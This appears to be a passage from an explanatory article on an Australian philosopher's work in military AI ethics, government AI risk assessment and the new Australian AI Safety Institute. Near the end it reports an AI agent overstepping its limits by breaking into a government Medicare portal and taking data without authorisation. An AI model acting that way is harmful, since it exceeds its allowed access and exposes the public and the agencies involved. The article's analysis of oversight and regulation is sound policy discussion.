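1. **Scenarios.** A former military legal officer wrote cases in which soldiers face hard decisions with limited intelligence. The team used them to plan the user interface and the rules behind it.
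2. **Workshops.** Philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts worked out how software could support the law of war. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.
3. **Data questions.** Using a worksheet from the Open Data Institute, engineers and military staff asked where the data came from, whether it was biased, and what would happen if the system mislabelled something.
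4. **Risk matrix.** The team listed the resulting risks, assigned people to deal with them, and reviewed the list at every project milestone.

Roberson and her co-authors say this work led to several features of the product. The team changed how it trained the AI and can trace each neural network back to its training data and test results. Operators can see the system's confidence and the estimated probability of blast damage. They also need training in when to cross-check its output, and humans remain responsible for the decision to attack.

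The article is good evidence that a small company can carry out the method, but weak evidence that the method makes weapons safer. It gives no error rates and does not compare soldiers using Athena AI with soldiers working without it. Further testing was under way. The project is also not an independent trial of the method, because some of its own techniques went into the 2021 report.

All six authors also had ties to the project or its funder. Stephen Bornstein worked for Athena AI. Roberson, Devitt, Scholz and Simon Ng worked for TAS, which had funded the project with Queensland. Rain Liivoja was at the University of Queensland's law school but also co-led TAS's work on ethics and law. They were well placed to describe what the team did, but outsiders with test data should judge whether it worked.

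Such a test should examine what operators do when the software gives no warning. Athena AI flags what soldiers must not attack. If it misses a faded red cross, a tired operator may take the lack of a warning as permission to fire. The software could then prevent some mistakes while making others more likely.

Declassified Australia reports that Red Cat, which makes drones for the United States, uses Athena AI's capabilities. The publication calls their possible use in other weapons "a dangerous step towards fully autonomous weapons". Roberson's team describes a product that leaves the decision to a human. But software that can identify protected people would also be useful in a weapon that selected its own targets, and the original developer's risk matrix cannot control what a later buyer builds.

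Defence applied the method at least once more. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) used it for DSTG on an imagined command-and-control system. Such an exercise can find ethical problems early, but it can't show whether the safeguards would work in use.

### Tools for developers and operators

TAS also produced two free-standing resources. One, the RAS-Gateway, is a website for people who operate robotic and autonomous systems, many of whom face rules written for crewed vessels and aircraft. Advance Queensland, a state government programme, describes three tools on the site. The first helps operators of autonomous vessels find out which regulations apply, the second translates the rules for avoiding collisions at sea into guidance for uncrewed vessels, and the third helps drone operators assess risks in the air and on the ground. The site also has information on two Queensland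 test ranges, one for marine systems near Townsville and one for aircraft in Cloncurry. TAS later surveyed operators to find out whether they were using the site.

The Responsible AI for Defence Toolkit gives developers of military AI a checklist with eight groups of questions: what the AI does, how its developers built it, how it interacts with people, what data it takes in, what it puts out, whom or what it affects, where the military will use it, and how it fits into the wider system of control. The questions about whom the AI affects are useful because they make developers think about people outside the project.

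### Bad, mad and cooked

By 2022 Devitt was asking how these systems affect the people who use them. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt 2022) starts from an argument by the political scientist Neta Crawford. When soldiers kill civilians, militaries tend to blame "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have broken down under the strain of war. Crawford thinks this hides the deaths that follow predictably from an institution's own rules, training and choice of weapons. Devitt adds a third category, "cooked apples", for decent people whose military puts them in situations where they can't act well, and who then take the blame or blame themselves.

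Her argument is that people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, are able to act, and are free to make the decision. Someone who lacked vital information is not to blame unless she kept herself ignorant. AI can weaken all three conditions. It may supply a conclusion the operator can't check, leave too little time to step in, or make disagreement feel like disobedience. Devitt worries especially about chatbots, because fluent reasons in plain language can persuade people without making them think. In her 2021 chapter on weapons, she wanted operators to have knowledge that was not a matter of luck, and here she explains why they may be unable to have it.

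Her main example is a civilian one, the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one the year before, and had made the safety system less sensitive because its alerts were distracting. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The lone operator, who had been looking at her phone, was held legally responsible, and Uber escaped liability.

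Devitt accepts that the operator could have prevented the death by watching the road. But researchers have known since the 1940s, from studies of radar operators, that people who monitor a reliable machine stop paying attention. Uber put one person in that position. The case is a stronger argument for sharing the blame than for excusing the operator, because looking at a phone is more of a choice than letting one's mind wander.

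Devitt describes two ways in which such work can injure people morally. First, an operator may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure of the whole system. Devitt cites the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, and argues that nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems behind it, although according to her own source those punished included a general. Second, an operator who watches a target closely over a screen may come to feel the person's humanity so strongly that the killing violates her own beliefs. The opposite danger is that she feels nothing. Devitt wants soldiers to be morally engaged without being morally injured, and borrows Aristotle's idea of virtue as a mean between two vices.

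She does not reject military AI. She draws on Larry Lewis's analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, which suggests that software could warn of civilians moving into a target area, detect changes since the last damage estimate, catch when forces have followed the wrong vehicle, and recognise protected symbols. Devitt and Scholz also worked with Lewis on a proposed communications network to help protect civilians in war.

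Her first proposal is a set of interview questions for testing human-AI teams before deployment. Researchers would take operators through a decision and ask at which points they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement, or capable of deciding. Separate tests would measure how well they understood the situation. If operators consistently stopped feeling responsible at the same step, designers could change that step.

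The second is to adapt a workplace safety scorecard from New South Wales. Devitt gives examples of problems it might catch, such as a military taking a tool built to notice passing civilians and using it to target everyone who moves. Workplace safety law has limited reach in combat, but she points to a 2013 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court said that courts could more easily find fault with decisions about training and equipment made before deployment, which a scorecard could also influence.

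Devitt also suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing footage each operator sees, or spread the footage across a team. This might prevent trauma, but it might also produce the detachment she warns against. She leaves each country to decide how much its soldiers should see.

The most serious objection is to Devitt's claim that a military organisation can itself be morally responsible. An organisation cannot feel guilt or shame, so blaming it may mean that nobody answers for the harm. Devitt acknowledges the problem and replies that people do blame companies for what they do. This doesn't show that they are right to do so, and she ultimately adopts the claim as a premise. She could have relied on it less. In the Uber case, particular people decided to remove the second operator and turn down the alerts, and investigators can ask what those people knew without settling whether a company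 can be morally responsible.

The interview questions are also limited because they measure only whether someone felt responsible. A soldier can feel guilty about a death she could not have prevented, or feel untroubled by one she could have. Devitt's warnings about moral injury and detachment depend on this difference between feeling responsible and being responsible. A military that used her questions would still have to work out who had enough knowledge and control at each step to be responsible.

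## Government, the air force and the Australian AI Safety Institute

By January 2024 Conroy was working on AI assurance for the Queensland Government. AI assurance means gathering and checking evidence that an AI system is safe, lawful and fit for its use. Her earlier checklists were for people building military systems, but she was now writing for public servants, many of whom would buy their AI from a vendor and have little idea how it worked.

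### The Queensland risk assessment

Conroy wrote the first draft of the Foundational AI Risk Assessment, or FAIRA, according to the document history in the Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline* (2024). Government teams revised it through two rounds of consultation, split it into a guideline and a framework, and released both in September 2024. The state introduced its AI governance policy the same month. The policy requires agencies to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment before they use AI, according to Crown Law's *Release of Queensland Government Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

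The form itself is in the Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (2024). Technical staff, policy staff, subject experts and the officials accountable for the system fill it in together over several workshops. One of its examples is a public chatbot that draws on scientific databases to tell people about Queensland's plants and animals. With a few invented details, an agency proposing such a chatbot would proceed like this:

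1. The team describes the system by answering questions about nine components. These cover what data the chatbot uses, who is accountable for it, whom its answers affect and how those people will find out that AI is involved. If answers go out before a human has checked them, the team has to justify that.
2. The team lists the benefits and risks under each of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles: wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability, and accountability. Under reliability, it might note that someone could ask about a snake in the garden and wrongly learn that it is harmless.
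3. The team chooses controls from a table of common ones and adapts them. It might try the chatbot on a small group first, block questions about venom and give users a way to contact a responsible human.
4. The agency puts the risks through its ordinary risk process. It rates how likely and how serious each one is, then decides whether to reduce it, share it, accept it or avoid it by dropping the chatbot.

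Much of this comes from Conroy's defence work. Eight of the nine components match the eight groups of questions in the Responsible AI for Defence Toolkit, a project she led, and the ninth, monitoring and evaluation, was added. FAIRA also refers teams to research on a workplace safety scorecard, the kind of tool she had wanted to adapt for soldiers.

The assessment continues after the chatbot goes live. Under the current version of the Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline*, agencies update a FAIRA when a system enters a new phase, when something goes wrong, or when people start using it for a different purpose. High-risk systems need continuous performance data and reviews twice a year. Low-risk trials can use a shorter form, the *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment-LITE*.

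Like the defence checklist, FAIRA has no pass mark. Agencies also rate risks on their own scales, and according to the guideline such variations "do not matter". They would make agencies harder to compare, however, since one might rate the snake problem a medium risk and another a high one. The Queensland Audit Office found in 2025–26 that the state's AI governance framework was "effectively designed", but that better guidance on ethical risk assessments would help agencies apply it more consistently. Because this finding is about the framework's design, it does not show that the assessments have prevented harm.

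### The national framework

Conroy also contributed to the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which federal, state and territory ministers agreed to that June. It lists five general mechanisms, or "cornerstones", that governments should have in place: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. It also sets out practices under each of the eight ethics principles. An agency buying an AI system, for example, should make sure the contract provides for proof of performance testing and can adapt as the technology changes.

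Conroy's share of the framework is hard to establish. Her ASPI biography calls her its "lead contributor", and Daily Nous calls her a coauthor, but the title pages list only the governments as authors. The Digital Transformation Agency (2024), which advises the federal government on technology, describes nearly a year of work by a group that the Commonwealth and New South Wales chaired. The group started from a 2022 New South Wales framework. Conroy may well have done much of the drafting, but she was one contributor to a joint project.

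Each government agreed to align with the framework but also develops its own assurance process, so the ABC News report that governments adopted it as "the national standard" is loosely true. Queensland's process is FAIRA, whose list of values comes directly from the national framework.

### Iterative unleashing

In November 2025, New Zealand officials held a meeting on AI for the heads of regulatory agencies, where Conroy presented a diagram of a method she calls "iterative unleashing". An organisation starts with a small, low-risk trial, watches it closely, and remains able to pause or stop it. It uses what it learns to decide whether to go further.

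The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) includes the method and credits her. Her ASPI biography dates the guidance to February 2026, but the ministry published it in May and announced it on the 27th in *Helping regulators use AI with confidence*. Most of its readers were beginners with AI; in a 2025 census of New Zealand public servants, 67% had never tried it for work.

The ministry turned the idea into six steps in a short companion guide, *Grow as you learn*. Staff first learn how a tool produces its answers and where it is unreliable. Leaders then say which kinds of experiment they will allow, and the agency looks for a narrow problem where people can easily check the output, such as finding common themes in public submissions. It runs a small pilot, builds confidence before attempting anything larger, and shares the results with other regulators. A pilot that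 exposes bad data or unprepared staff counts as a success, because the agency has found the problem while the project is still small. Only authorised people make decisions about licences or enforcement.

The method is sensible for reversible office work, but small trials are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a tool that checks licence applications makes a serious mistake once in every 500 cases. A pilot of 100 cases has an 82% chance of showing no such mistake:

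(499/500)^100 ≈ 0.82

If the agency then used the tool on 50,000 applications a year, it could expect about 100 serious mistakes. The regular reviews that the ministry recommends as use expands would help, but an agency would still need to work out how many cases it had to check before finding no serious mistakes was useful evidence. Iterative unleashing also requires someone who can stop it, and a government can't stop a powerful model that a foreign company has already released.

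### A helper on the Poseidon

Conroy is also a reservist in the Royal Australian Air Force, where she is the Responsible AI Lead. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) gives her rank as wing commander and places her in Jericho Disruptive Innovation, an air force unit. It describes the first flight of an AI system aboard one of the air force's P-8A Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft.

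The flight took place during the 2025 Talisman Sabre military exercise. Australia, Britain and the United States had developed the system under AUKUS, their defence technology partnership, and tested it during a US Navy exercise that March. An Australian navy branch led the work. The models collect, analyse and classify undersea data to help crews find and identify an adversary faster. Conroy worked with 11 Squadron, which flies the Poseidon. "AI is a helper, not a decider," she said, adding that the operators were always in control.

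Her description of who gives the orders is accurate, but a system that classifies data also affects which decisions the crew thinks it has to make. If it labels a submarine as a whale, a busy operator may never look at that contact again, even though nobody has handed over a decision. Conroy discussed this danger in her 2022 paper on "cooked apples". Defence's account of the flight doesn't include how often the system was wrong or how often the crew caught the error, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether the Poseidon's crew avoided the danger.

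### The May 2026 appointment

ABC News first reported her next job, calling her the "inaugural general manager" of the Australian AI Safety Institute in its headline. Two unnamed sources told the broadcaster that she had started earlier in May. The industry department confirmed the appointment but gave her title as general manager, AI governance. A spokesperson said her team was "working to establish" the Institute, which had not yet opened.

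The two titles probably describe the same job. The department had advertised for a *General Manager, AI Safety Institute* who would be accountable for setting up the body. The advertisement listed suitable fields of study, from computer science and mathematics to economics and law. It did not name philosophy, but the list ended with "other relevant disciplines". By July, Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young were calling her the Institute's general manager in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*.

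ASPI used the same title in about August 2026 and listed three other current posts. She was still the air force's Responsible AI Lead, an adjunct professor at QUT's robotics centre and an adjunct associate professor at the University of Queensland. ASPI listed her Queensland Government job among her previous roles.

### Tasks, powers and budget

Australia's AI Safety Institute aims to analyse and test new AI models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and shape how people develop and govern AI in ways that suit Australia's interests. It has its own technical specialists and works with CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security.

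When Ayres, the industry minister, announced the Institute in November 2025, he said the government would give it the capability to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes a narrower role under the national AI plan, in which the Institute only advises the regulators that enforce those laws and is not a regulator itself. The ABC reporter who covered Conroy's appointment wrote in a newsletter, *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, that the body "has no real powers".

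The British institute, widely seen as the leader in the field, has no power to demand access to models either. It depends on the goodwill of the companies, and that arrangement has come under threat, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But the institute is well funded. The table's figures are in Australian dollars and come from Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*, except for Singapore's figure, which comes from Weatherall (2026), *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*.

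| Institute | Funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.9 million over four years | $7.5 million |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million |
| Singapore | About $11 million a year | $11 million |
| United Kingdom | $120 million a year | $120 million |

Canada has about 50% more people than Australia, so the two countries spend roughly the same per person. But comparing them per person makes Australia's spending look better than it is, because testing a model costs as much in a small country as in a large one.

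Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the big challenge would be giving "meaningful support and advice" on this budget. He thought the Institute would have to choose its subjects carefully. Some experts want it to focus on what the most advanced models may be able to do in future, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Others want it to deal with scams, discrimination and unsafe products that are already hurting people.

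A few weeks after the appointment, Senator David Pocock, an independent, brought up the Institute's budget at a Senate hearing. He also asked why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment, and said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI. Ayres replied that the Institute had received "substantial investment" and was only one part of the national AI plan. He said it was recruiting more staff and would get stronger over time. He also defended its place inside the department, noting that the British and Canadian institutes are also inside government departments.

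Ayres was right about the structure, but that did not answer Pocock's point about money. Australia's institute is organised like Britain's but has about a sixteenth of the yearly budget, so it cannot do as much testing. It can reduce the gap by sharing work, and in May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes that give it access to their testing methods and expertise. The arrangement makes sense, although it leaves Australia partly dependent on what its partners choose to test.

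### Priorities and the multi-agent report

Conroy set out her plans at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July 2026. Weatherall reports that she intended to work on both immediate harms to Australians, especially the most marginalised and vulnerable, and risks from the most advanced models. The plans addressed concerns from both camps but did not settle which work would take priority when money ran short. Many at the forum supported a much bigger budget.

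In a speech there, *AI Safety Forum*, assistant technology minister Charlton said the Institute had begun testing advanced models with technical partners in its first month of operations. Its staff included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and Paul Salmon was about to join as head of safety science research. With the Institute's support, CSIRO was leading a project on how humans can oversee and check very capable AI systems. Ed Husic, a former Labor technology minister, welcomed the news but complained that the government had wasted a year.

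In August, the Institute released a report on multi-agent risks, based on research by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. An AI agent is a system that can plan and act with limited supervision, for instance by ordering stock or booking appointments. The main finding, as Solomon (2026) summarises it in *When AI agents interact*, is that agents that are each safe may not be safe together.

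Suppose, for example, that ten shops each have an agent that orders extra stock whenever a supplier's price starts to rise, and the supplier's agent raises the price whenever orders increase. Each rule is reasonable, but together the agents can turn a small price rise into a rush of orders and a shortage. Someone who tested each agent alone would find nothing wrong.

The danger depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs all of them can set the rules and monitor them, and should test them together as one system. When agents from different companies deal with each other, no single organisation is in charge, so the companies should agree beforehand on safeguards, monitoring and when to call in a human. The open web is the riskiest setting, because an agent may meet others whose owners it cannot identify. Businesses using agents there should assume that someone may attack or manipulate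 them, and limit what the agents can reach inside the organisation. The Institute cannot make businesses follow this guidance.

### The Medicare breach and the proposed regulator

In his July speech, Charlton urged Australia to get ahead of misbehaving AI while the behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". Such behaviour had already occurred outside the lab on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, an Australian government website, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the portal as public-facing, and it is unclear whether the agent's actions broke any Australian law.

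The government had earlier dropped plans for a single AI law and a central regulator, preferring to rely on existing agencies. It had begun to change this policy before it learned of the breach. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027, as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported. On 10 November he added a dedicated AI safety regulator to the plan.

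The Institute would remain separate from the regulator and act as its technical examiner. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Institute would carry out independent safety assessments of models. The regulator could penalise companies that refused to allow independent checks, broke mandatory safety and security rules, or failed to report cyber security incidents quickly. According to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would also have to assess their own risks and keep publishing information about their safety frameworks. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One was to consider changes to criminal law, possibly including a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm.

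Conroy's team would gain leverage that the British institute lacks, because a company that refused a check could face a penalty. It is much less certain that the team's tests would have prevented the June breach. Testers can try only some of the situations an agent will meet, and OpenAI did not stop this breach despite having far more staff and knowledge of its own system. The reporting rule deals more directly with what went wrong, since the government did not know for three months that an agent had entered its website.

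The plan would also make the Institute's work harder. An adviser can tell a minister that a model looks risky and explain the doubts. If the regulator relied on the same assessment to penalise a company, the company's lawyers would want to know how the Institute ran the test, how often it gives a wrong result, and whether another laboratory could repeat it. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who do this testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society wants the government to set clear capability requirements for them.
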